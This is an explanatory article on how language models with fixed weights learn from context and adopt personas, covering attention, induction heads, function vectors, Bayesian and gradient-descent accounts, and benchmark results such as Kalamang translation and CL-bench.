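# In-context learning and simulated personas in language models with fixed weights

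## Fixed weights, context and characters

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It can answer a question, write software or hold a conversation by adding one likely fragment after another. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called *weights*. Developers set the weights during training and then normally leave them alone, so chatting with the model doesn't change them. A model whose weights stay fixed while people use it is called a *frozen model*.

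A model with fixed weights can behave very differently at the end of a conversation than at the start. It can use a word its user invented a minute ago, apply the rules of an unpublished game, or answer in the voice of a Victorian clergyman because the last few pages were in that voice. Apart from randomness in word choice, such changes can come only from the text in the model's context.

### One sentence on its way through a model

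In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the fragment "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, uses 12,288 numbers for each token. The lists pass through a stack of *layers* (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adjusts them a little. A *forward pass* is one run through the stack, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. To write a longer answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

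Each layer does its work in two steps. In the *attention* step, information moves between tokens; in the feed-forward step, the network processes each token separately. Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, compare attention to a matchmaking service. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the token "his" carries a query that amounts to "looking for a male person". The token "John" carries a key that fits, so the network copies information about John across to "his". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard formula for one such operation:

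$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold a query, a key and a value for every token. The network computes them by multiplying each token's current list of numbers by some of its weights. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every query against every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into proportions that add up to one. The values are the content that passes between tokens. The mask $M$ blocks each token from receiving information from later tokens.

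The weights behind this formula don't change during use, but the queries, keys and values depend on the text, so a fixed network can route information differently for each document.

Because the mask prevents each token from attending to later ones, adding text at the end doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The program can therefore compute them once and store them in the *key-value cache*, which attention uses when processing later tokens. The cache grows as a conversation continues, but the weights don't change.

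The *context* is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token, including its own output. Anthropic's developer documentation also counts the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2, a current model in late 2026. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

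Answering the Dallas prompt takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt contains neither, so the model has to get both from its weights. Lindsey and colleagues traced the activity inside the network and found a pattern representing Texas on the way to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped this intermediate step. To test whether the Texas pattern affected the answer, they replaced it with a California pattern taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Both steps of the reasoning take place within a single forward pass. Their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this case shows that such two-step reasoning exists but is little evidence of how common it is.

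An older experiment, which Lee and Trott recount, shows that context can supply a fact that a model can no longer produce from its weights. Researchers at Brown University asked GPT-2 for the capital of Poland. In the 24-layer version they studied, the feed-forward step of layer 20 converted "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they switched that step off, the model no longer answered correctly. With the step still off, they put the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt, and the model got the answer right again, probably because attention copied the name from there.

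### Why predicting text means modelling people

The weights start out as random numbers. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and, token by token, adjust the weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. After "I like my coffee with cream and", the probability of "sugar" should go up. Formally, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of

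$$-\sum_{t}\log p_{\theta}(z_{t+1}\mid z_{\le t})$$

where $z_{\le t}$ is the text so far and $z_{t+1}$ is the token that follows. GPT-3's training text ran to about 500 billion words; by Lee and Trott's estimate, a child meets roughly 100 million by the age of ten. A network that has had only this training is a *base model*.

People wrote most of that text, and what a person writes next depends on what that person knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story that a base model helped write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To assign that continuation a high probability, a predictor has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Similarly, the next post on a web forum depends on who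 is posting. A character like this, with beliefs, aims and a manner, is called a *persona*.

How well models represent other minds is open to dispute. The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested them on stories such as one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The model has to work out what Sam thinks is in the bag. Lee and Trott report that the 2020 version of GPT-3 answered almost 40 percent of such questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 95 percent in 2023. But small changes to the stories made GPT-3 do much worse, so the scores may partly reflect peculiarities of the test.

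A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. One way to make it act as an assistant is to give it text that a helpful answer is likely to follow. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined film script in which a person talks to an AI assistant, but the assistant's reply has been torn off. A text predictor can fill in the missing reply. An early method did almost the same thing, without changing any weights, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

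In *post-training*, developers train the base model on dialogues, adjusting its weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. This produces a default persona, *the Assistant*. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network that generates its words, much as a character is distinct from its author. They propose that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona that pretraining had already made available.

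Context can still change the character a model plays. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which the prompt introduced the coming translation as the work of a "masterful French translator". With the same weights, that one line produced better translations than a simple prompt with a few worked examples.

### A new word without new weights

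The term *in-context learning* comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In it, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested whether a model could take on a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. The usual method at the time was *fine-tuning*, which changes a trained model's weights through further training, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Their few-shot tests typically used 10 to 100 examples, all in the context, and left the weights unchanged.

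One test of GPT-3 used invented words. A prompt explained that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift," and added that it loved to play the instrument at home. When another prompt explained that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other", which is awkward but has a plausible past tense. The prompt also contained earlier invented words with sample sentences, which showed what sort of answer was wanted, but GPT-3 could not have encountered the test words in training.

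Fine-tuning could have taught GPT-3 the same word by changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes $\theta$ for the weights and $s$ for whatever state the system carries along. In-context learning changes only the state, from $s_n$ to $s_{n+1}$, and leaves $\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n$. Zewe (2023), in *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, remarks that the model then seems to pick up a task "without learning anything at all". Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether "learning" is the right word. Their term covers both a model that works out a new task from scratch and one that recognises a pattern from its training. Theories of the mechanism differ on much the same question.

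Six sentences about made-up words are only anecdotal evidence, but later tests measured the ability. In *WinoDict* (2022), Google's PaLM had to interpret sentences containing invented words. Without a definition in the prompt, it did about as well as random guessing, as expected. A definition helped, but PaLM still did clearly worse than on the same problems with ordinary words.

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested models on real words too new for them to know, taken from a collection of 4,271 recent Korean coinages with their dates. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of February 2026, correctly defined 19.5 percent of the words newer than that cutoff when given only the word, presumably because some of them are compounds of familiar parts. Adding one sentence that showed the word in use raised this to 41.5 percent.

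The models were much better at choosing the right word for a gap in a sentence than at defining words. Even for words they could not define, they chose correctly among four options 85.9 percent of the time. This is a reason for some caution about the Gigamuru example, because a plausible sentence is weaker evidence of having learned a word than a correct definition, and the prompt had already supplied the definition.

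### What disappears when the context ends

GPT-3 loses the definition of "Gigamuru" when a new conversation starts, because the definition was only in the earlier context and its traces were only in that context's key-value cache. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a forum post, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses this loss to classify methods. Some techniques adjust part of a network while it processes a text, and the paper counts these as in-context learning too, because what they acquire does not outlast the context.

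To carry information into a later conversation, the model can write notes that software places in the next context, where the model reads them like any other text. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the old conversation, but then its weights are no longer fixed. Neither method automatically amounts to *continual learning*, meaning lasting gains in knowledge and skill during use, each building on earlier ones. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that models often learn a new task well in context, but that there is no universal recipe for transferring what they learn beyond that context.

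### Tracking, applying, building

"Learning from context" covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a user pastes in the rulebook of a new board game and starts to play.

Suppose a model's context contains the rulebook for a board game and a record of play. The model is *tracking information* if it can say who holds the blue counter forty moves after the context states it. It is *applying a rule* if it reads that a piece may jump only over pieces of its own colour, then correctly rejects an illegal jump in a position the rulebook never shows. It is *building concepts* if it acquires concepts that can support further concepts. For example, it might notice that a certain formation cannot lose pieces, name the formation, and use the name to work out a plan that can't be understood without that concept.

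These distinctions divide a continuum. Lampinen and colleagues define in-context learning as any case in which earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts. They place memory at the simple end, where a network trained to store and reproduce patterns can do so with patterns that were not in its training data. A prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye", is further along because the model has to infer the relation and apply it. The continuum extends to more complex adaptation.

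Learning the word "Gigamuru" was one of the easier cases. GPT-3 already had the concept of a musical instrument, so the task was largely to keep track of which familiar concept the new word stood for. The results in *WinoDict* are consistent with this, since PaLM did better with an invented word when the prompt gave a synonym instead of a definition.

Linear algebra is the most common example of the hard end, and it dominates the discussion under the 2026 forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Its concepts (matrix, basis, rank, determinant, eigenvector) depend on one another, and a student who doesn't understand matrix multiplication can make little use of the definition of an eigenvector. In a field like this, earlier learning should speed up later learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a mathematician who, after learning hundreds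 of concepts, picks up the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. The essay suggests that current language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning.

A good score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of ability on the others. A model can quote the textbook's definition of an eigenvector by tracking what the text says, and compute one by following the textbook's rule. It can do both without being able to use the concept to work out another idea.

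Fixed weights raise two questions. The first is how much a model can learn from context alone, especially whether it can form concepts in a field its training never covered. The second is how far context can change who the model seems to be, since the Assistant is itself a character whose lines depend on all the preceding text.

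## How a network with fixed weights adapts as it reads

GPT-3 could use the word "Gigamuru" after reading one sentence about it, so something in its fixed weights must make this kind of learning possible. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still calls in-context learning "poorly understood", though parts of it are now fairly clear. Some of the proposed mechanisms are components that researchers can find in a network and switch off. Others describe the calculation that the whole network effectively performs, and the evidence for those is harder to interpret. The proposals also differ in how much they suggest that a model works out a new task rather than recognising one from training.

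### Copying what came next last time

The simplest mechanism continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story introduces someone called Orla Venn, and many pages later the text reads "Orla", a model can predict "Venn" because it followed "Orla" earlier, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

An attention step consists of several operations, called *heads*, that run side by side, each with its own weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explained how two heads in different layers do the copying. A previous-token head writes into every token a record of the token before it, so "Venn" is marked as preceded by "Orla". When the model reaches the later "Orla", an *induction head* in a higher layer issues a query for tokens preceded by "Orla". The key at "Venn" matches, so the head copies the name across and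 "Venn" becomes more probable. Together, the two heads complete $[A][B]\dots[A]$ with $[B]$, whatever $A$ and $B$ are. The record has to exist before a query can match it, and in their experiments with attention-only models, induction heads appeared in models with two layers but not in those with one.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models, since a head that accepts approximate matches could complete a pattern from a similar one. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap widened abruptly early in training, while induction heads were forming. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced the gap. The researchers acknowledged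 that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. They found that the training time before a head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes training take about four times as long.

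Later experiments on language models gave mixed results. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The models then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-weight model kept only some of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. However, copying ought to matter most for artificial sequences.

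Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion weights on more ordinary language tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones, as long as the experimenters left in place another set of heads that carry information about the task. This conflicts with Olsson and colleagues' findings largely because the two studies measured different abilities under the name "in-context learning". In most of the models, induction heads mattered more for the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, while the other set mattered more for learning from examples.

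### A task packed into a list of numbers

A prompt might pair hot with cold and up with down, then end with "early". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a model that has read such pairs contains a representation of the task "give the opposite", and they extracted it.

They first recorded what each attention head produced at the last token of many such prompts, and averaged the results head by head. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they kept the ten heads with the strongest effect. The *function vector* for a task $t$ is the sum of those heads'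 average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is what head $a$ produces on average when the prompt demonstrates task $t$.

Adding $v_t$ to the model's internal state made it much more accurate when the prompt contained no examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translations, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of that success the vector reproduces. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word X, it usually means" with the opposite of X, but with the vector added, it did so about two times in three.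 Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, similarly found that a single vector computed from the examples could often replace them.

A function vector is more like the name of a procedure than the procedure itself. Todd and colleagues found that it worked when they added it in the early or middle layers but lost most of its effect in the late ones, presumably because later layers have to carry out the task. For an antonym task, the knowledge that "late" is the opposite of "early" was already in the weights. This looks like recognition of a known task, but the set of tasks isn't quite a fixed list, because the researchers could to some extent add function vectors together to get a vector for a combined task.

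Yin and Steinhardt found that removing these heads, while leaving the induction heads alone, clearly damaged learning from examples in all twelve models. The damage relative to removing induction heads grew with model size. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and changed during training, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

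### Choosing among tasks seen in training

GPT-3 can learn from lists of examples, which is odd because nobody trained it to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced the ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A page of short biographies, for example, usually keeps one format throughout, such as name, nationality, occupation. A model that works out the format from the first few lines predicts the rest better, and pretraining rewards better prediction.

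A prompt can exploit the same inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the hidden thing that the lines share a *concept* and write the prediction as

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

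The overall prediction is an average of the predictions that would be right under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt.

Suppose that before reading any examples, the model gives 80 percent probability to "lines of this kind state an occupation" and 20 percent to "they state a nationality", and that each example is ten times as likely under the nationality concept. After one example, the odds are 200 to 80 in favor of nationality, or 71 percent. After two, they are 2,000 to 80, or 96 percent, and the weighted average of the two predictions is almost entirely the nationality prediction. Each further example multiplies the odds by ten, so a handful can be enough. The hidden variable could also be the character whose words the model is continuing.

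Real prompts complicate this because they often list unconnected examples, which natural documents rarely do. A biography, for instance, rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds, given enough examples, if each example provides more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. The proof assumes that each document comes from a hidden Markov model (a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each) and that the network has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly.

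They also trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In one setting, a 4-layer transformer reached about 60 percent accuracy and a 16-layer one about 85 percent. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from a single concept, since there was nothing to infer, and when the prompts used concepts from outside the original five.

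That last failure follows from the theory's assumption that the prompt's concept is among those seen in training. If in-context learning were only Bayesian selection, a model could use context to identify a task it already knew, but not to learn a new one. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned operations such as copying or reordering might partly overcome this limit by combining them with new content.

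Researchers haven't settled whether large language models behave like Bayesian reasoners. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Dalal and Misra argued that the models' in-context learning is consistent with Bayesian learning, while Falck and colleagues found that it violates the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that a forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction as the forecaster reads more data drawn from the forecast itself. A Bayesian learner must satisfy it when the order of the data doesn't matter. Bayesian learning may still be a good approximation of what the models do, but it isn't an exact description.

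### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A very different proposal is that the network runs a small learning algorithm while it reads. Researchers usually test this with a numerical puzzle. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set out a standard version, in which the prompt lists inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function and the transformer has to give the output for a new input. The function changes with every prompt, so the weights can only store a way of finding the answer.

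Developers train networks with gradient descent. Each step measures the error on the examples, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer of *linear attention*, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, can produce exactly the prediction that one such step would give.

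Suppose a prompt contains two input-output examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, followed by the input 3. The rule is to double the input, so the correct output is 6.

First, ordinary gradient descent. The model to fit is $y=wx$, with starting weight $w=0$, and the error to reduce is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2$$

Its slope at $w=0$ is $\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)x_i=(-2)(1)+(-4)(2)=-10$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes $w$ by $0.1\times 10$, from 0 to 1. The prediction for input 3 is therefore $1\times 3=3$. (Von Oswald and colleagues divide the error by the number of examples. That only rescales the learning rate.)

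Suppose a linear attention layer uses each example's input as its key and its output as its value, and the query is 3. The scores are key times query, so $1\times3=3$ for one example and $2\times3=6$ for the other. Multiplying each score by its value and adding gives $3\times2+6\times4=30$. If the layer's fixed weights include a scaling factor of 0.1, the output is 3. This matches the earlier result because both procedures compute $0.1\times\sum_i y_i x_i\times 3$. Gradient descent first builds a new weight and then applies it to the query, while attention compares the query with each example without building that weight.

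A prediction of 3 is only halfway to 6, but more layers bring it closer. In the construction, each layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each output. After one layer the examples are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and the next layer repeats the calculation on them.

| Layers | What is left of the two outputs | Prediction for 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 6 |
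| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

Each layer multiplies the error by $1-0.1\times(1^2+2^2)=0.5$. The number of layers caps the number of steps in one forward pass.

Training can find suitable weights, which a construction only shows to exist. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on puzzles with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions, and its weights after harmless rescaling, nearly matched those of one step of gradient descent. Networks with several layers resembled several steps, and were faster than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) describes a related result by Ahn and colleagues, in which transformers learn a version of gradient descent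 that adapts its steps to the data.

All these results came from networks trained only on regression problems, mostly without the softmax that language models use. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context in a similar way, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Context rewritten as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger-sounding result, that context has the same effect on the output of any transformer as a change in its weights.

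Let $a$ be the attention output for the last token when the context is absent. Adding the context shifts it to $a+d$. The feed-forward step then multiplies this by a fixed weight matrix $W$, which gives $W(a+d)=Wa+Wd$. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change $U$ in the weights such that

$$(W+U)a=W(a+d)$$

which means that $Ua$ must equal $Wd$. As long as $a$ isn't zero, one solution is

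$$U=\frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}$$

because $a^{\top}a=|a|^2$, and so $Ua=(Wd)\,a^{\top}a/|a|^2=Wd$. Everything after this point in the feed-forward step receives the same numbers either way, so it produces the same output. Of all the matrices that would do, this $U$ is the smallest, in the sense that the sum of its squared entries is lowest.

Take two-number lists with $a=(1,0)$, $d=(0,1)$ and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

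With the context, the network computes $W(1,1)=(3,7)$. Without it but with the changed weights, $(W+U)(1,0)=(3,7)$ as well.

The computer never calculates the change $U$, and the weights in its memory are still $W$. Without the context, $d$ is zero, so $U$ is zero too. Both $a$ and $d$ depend on the token that the model is processing, so a different question about the same context generally needs a different $U$. In the example, $U$ turns $(0,1)$ into zero, so it would have no effect on a query whose context-free output was $(0,1)$. Fine-tuning instead makes one change that applies to every later query.

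The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, so it is not evidence that the model has trained itself. Even if you feed random characters to a network with random weights, some $U$ will reproduce the result exactly. Dherin and colleagues point this out. They also write the token-by-token growth of $U$ as a kind of gradient descent, and note that one can rewrite any series of additions that way.

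The paper's separate evidence of useful learning comes from transformers trained on linear regression. The implicit updates reduced the error at about the same rate as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer transformer, a single fixed weight patch fitted on up to 100 queries also came close to reproducing the context's effect on unseen queries. So an explicit weight change can replace the context fairly well on simple numerical problems. These experiments don't show whether the same is true for a language model that has just read a rulebook.

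### Symbols without fixed meanings

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, built a puzzle that is closer than linear functions to reasoning with unfamiliar terms. They trained a 4-layer transformer on products in finite *groups*. A group is a set whose elements combine in pairs according to a few laws. The hours on a clock face, combined by addition, form a group, and so do the rotations and flips of a triangle. Each sequence contained about 200 facts of the form "$kb=i$". The researchers reassigned the 16 letters at random for every sequence, so $k$ might mean three hours in one and a flip in the next. The transformer could therefore infer a letter's meaning only from the other facts in the same sequence.

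The model learned the task almost perfectly, even when the context contained neither the product in question nor the same product in reverse order. Todd and colleagues then built sequences that isolated one way of reaching the answer at a time, and traced several of them inside the network:

- It copies a fact that has appeared before. A single head in the last layer does most of this, and when the researchers planted a false fact beside the true one, that head promoted both answers.
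- Where it can't find "$kc$", it copies the answer to "$ck$". This works in groups where order doesn't matter and misleads where it does.
- It recognises the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged. From "$dc=c$" it can get "$dp=p$".
- It eliminates answers. In a group, $x$ times different elements gives different results, so "$xb=g$" rules out $g$ as the answer to any other product that starts with $x$.

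The model scored between 97 and 100 percent on sequences designed for these strategies. It scored 60 percent on sequences that required chaining several facts through the associative law, so it had only partly learned that law.

It also did nearly perfectly on eight-element groups left out of training, reasonably well on semigroups (which keep the associative law but drop others), and very badly on magmas, where products follow no law. No learner could do well on magmas, because the other entries in an arbitrary multiplication table don't determine a missing one.

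This case falls between the two sides of the dispute over recognition and learning. The letters had new meanings every time, and the model inferred them from use. It did so by applying laws that held in every training sequence and that its weights had already absorbed. The experiment did not require the model to discover new laws for a new kind of structure.

### Outside the training range

Linear functions allow a finer test because researchers can control how far a new problem lies from the training problems. In *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, Letey (2025) analyzes exactly how many different functions a network must be trained on before it can handle a new one. She and her co-workers compared the error on new functions with the error on functions from training. Given plenty of training data and long contexts, the gap between the two errors shrinks steadily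 as the number of training functions grows, and it reaches zero when that number equals the number of inputs each function takes. A predictor that only chooses among the training functions needs many more of them to close the gap. The gap also dropped quickly in transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers.

In this setting, attention does more than select among functions seen in training, although Letey's new functions came from the same distribution as the training ones. Five concepts may have been too few for Xie and colleagues' transformers to learn anything more general, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

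Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested models further outside their training range. They trained more than 30 small transformers on straight lines, $f(x)=ax+b$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn from a normal distribution with a spread of 1. On lines from that range, even many of the small models had almost no error. When they widened the spread of $a$ and $b$ at test time, the average squared error of a 12-layer model rose to 2.9 at a spread of 5 and to 73.5 at a spread of 10. At a spread of 10, always answering zero would have given an error of about 199, and averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples would have given about 4. Two exact points determine a straight line, so a method such as least squares would have made no error.

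The models failed in a consistent way, with each one's predictions levelling off at certain "boundary values", usually close to the largest and smallest outputs in its training data. Training on a wider range pushed the boundaries out but made the models less precise within them. Naim and colleagues conclude that their models hadn't learned to work out $a$ and $b$ from the prompt, even if transformers can do so in theory.

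Their conclusion seems right for these models. The linear attention layer in the worked example has no ceiling. If both example outputs are multiplied by a hundred, its prediction is a hundred times larger too. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained linear layer kept matching gradient descent when the test inputs differed in scale from the training inputs. Naim and colleagues used the standard softmax, and training led to something else. So a transformer's ability to implement a general algorithm is poor evidence that a trained one does, and near-perfect scores on familiar ranges don't show whether it does. The experiment didn't test how far such ceilings carry over to large language models, whose training is far broader.

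### What turns up in language models

Of these mechanisms, researchers have located only induction heads and function vectors in pretrained language models and changed the models' behaviour by removing or inserting them. The largest model in these experiments was Llama 2, from 2023. The gradient-descent match and the algebraic strategies were found in small networks trained for the purpose. The Bayesian account rests on a theorem and experiments with artificial documents, and the evidence from language models is conflicting. The implicit weight update follows from algebra and holds for every transformer.

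*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) looked for the complete mechanism in three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Each prompt listed up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, and the model had to label a new sentence. For example, complaints might be labeled "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo". The model can't have learned in pretraining that "foo" marks a pleasant remark.

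The mechanism resembles an induction head that matches on meaning. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write into each label token the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the recorded ones and copy the labels whose class matches. Replacing an example sentence with one from the other class shifted the answer, but replacing it with a different sentence from the same class barely did. A separate signal indicates whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the copying heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy no particular label.

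Gao and Gao report "no step that resembles a gradient update". Their study covers one narrow task, so it doesn't rule out gradient-like learning on others. But it provides direct evidence from pretrained models, which suggests that they use lookup on this task.

Lookup can still override what the weights would otherwise favour. Gao and Gao used "animal" and "food" as labels and then swapped them, so the examples contradicted the words' meanings. The examples and the meanings had about equal influence in a model with 0.6 billion weights, but the examples outweighed the meanings by more than a third in an 8-billion-weight model from the same family. Both models had the same kinds of parts, but the relative strength of those parts changed with size.

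The lookup can use a class only if the network's internal state represents it in a form that the heads can read. Some of the test rules depended on parity, on digits or on the third letter of a word. When the network didn't already represent the relevant class in this way, more examples never made the rule usable. When Gao and Gao then wrote the missing class into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on those prompts rose from 50 percent, the chance level, to 71 percent.

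## Learning new rules and theories from a supplied text

Gao and Gao's models learned to label a sentence "foo" or "bar" from about a dozen examples, mostly by matching and copying. People often want a model to learn from something longer and less repetitive, such as a grammar, a legal code or a table of measurements. The training data of ordinary models already includes most published science, so a fair test needs material outside that data.

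### One language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models several hundred pages of reference material on the language, including a grammar, a word list and translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap in short letter sequences with a reference translation. The best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same material scored 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which had a much longer context, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

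In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement in Kalamang translation came from the examples. They got comparable translations by fine-tuning a conventional translation model. The Kalamang scores are therefore good evidence that a model can use translated sentences it has just read, but weak evidence that it can apply a grammatical rule from its description.

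### Invented laws, languages and data

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts for CL-bench, a test released in February 2026. Each context contains new knowledge that its tasks require. Some experts invented their material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. Others altered real material, for example by changing a mathematical definition, or used documents too recent or obscure for models to know well. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The average input is 10,400 tokens. The similarly named Continual Learning Bench, a separate Berkeley-led project, tests learning over a long series of tasks.

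The 1,899 tasks fall into four categories. In three of them, the text supplies knowledge, rules or procedures that the model has to apply, for example by deciding a court case or writing instructions from a product manual. The fourth, discovery and simulation, requires the model to find a pattern in data or reason inside a simulated environment. About half of the tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on earlier answers.

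Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks to check that models couldn't answer from their weights. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9 percent of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7 percent of the full set, the best result among ten models. The average was 17.2 percent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by five of the models.

| Model | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
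|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

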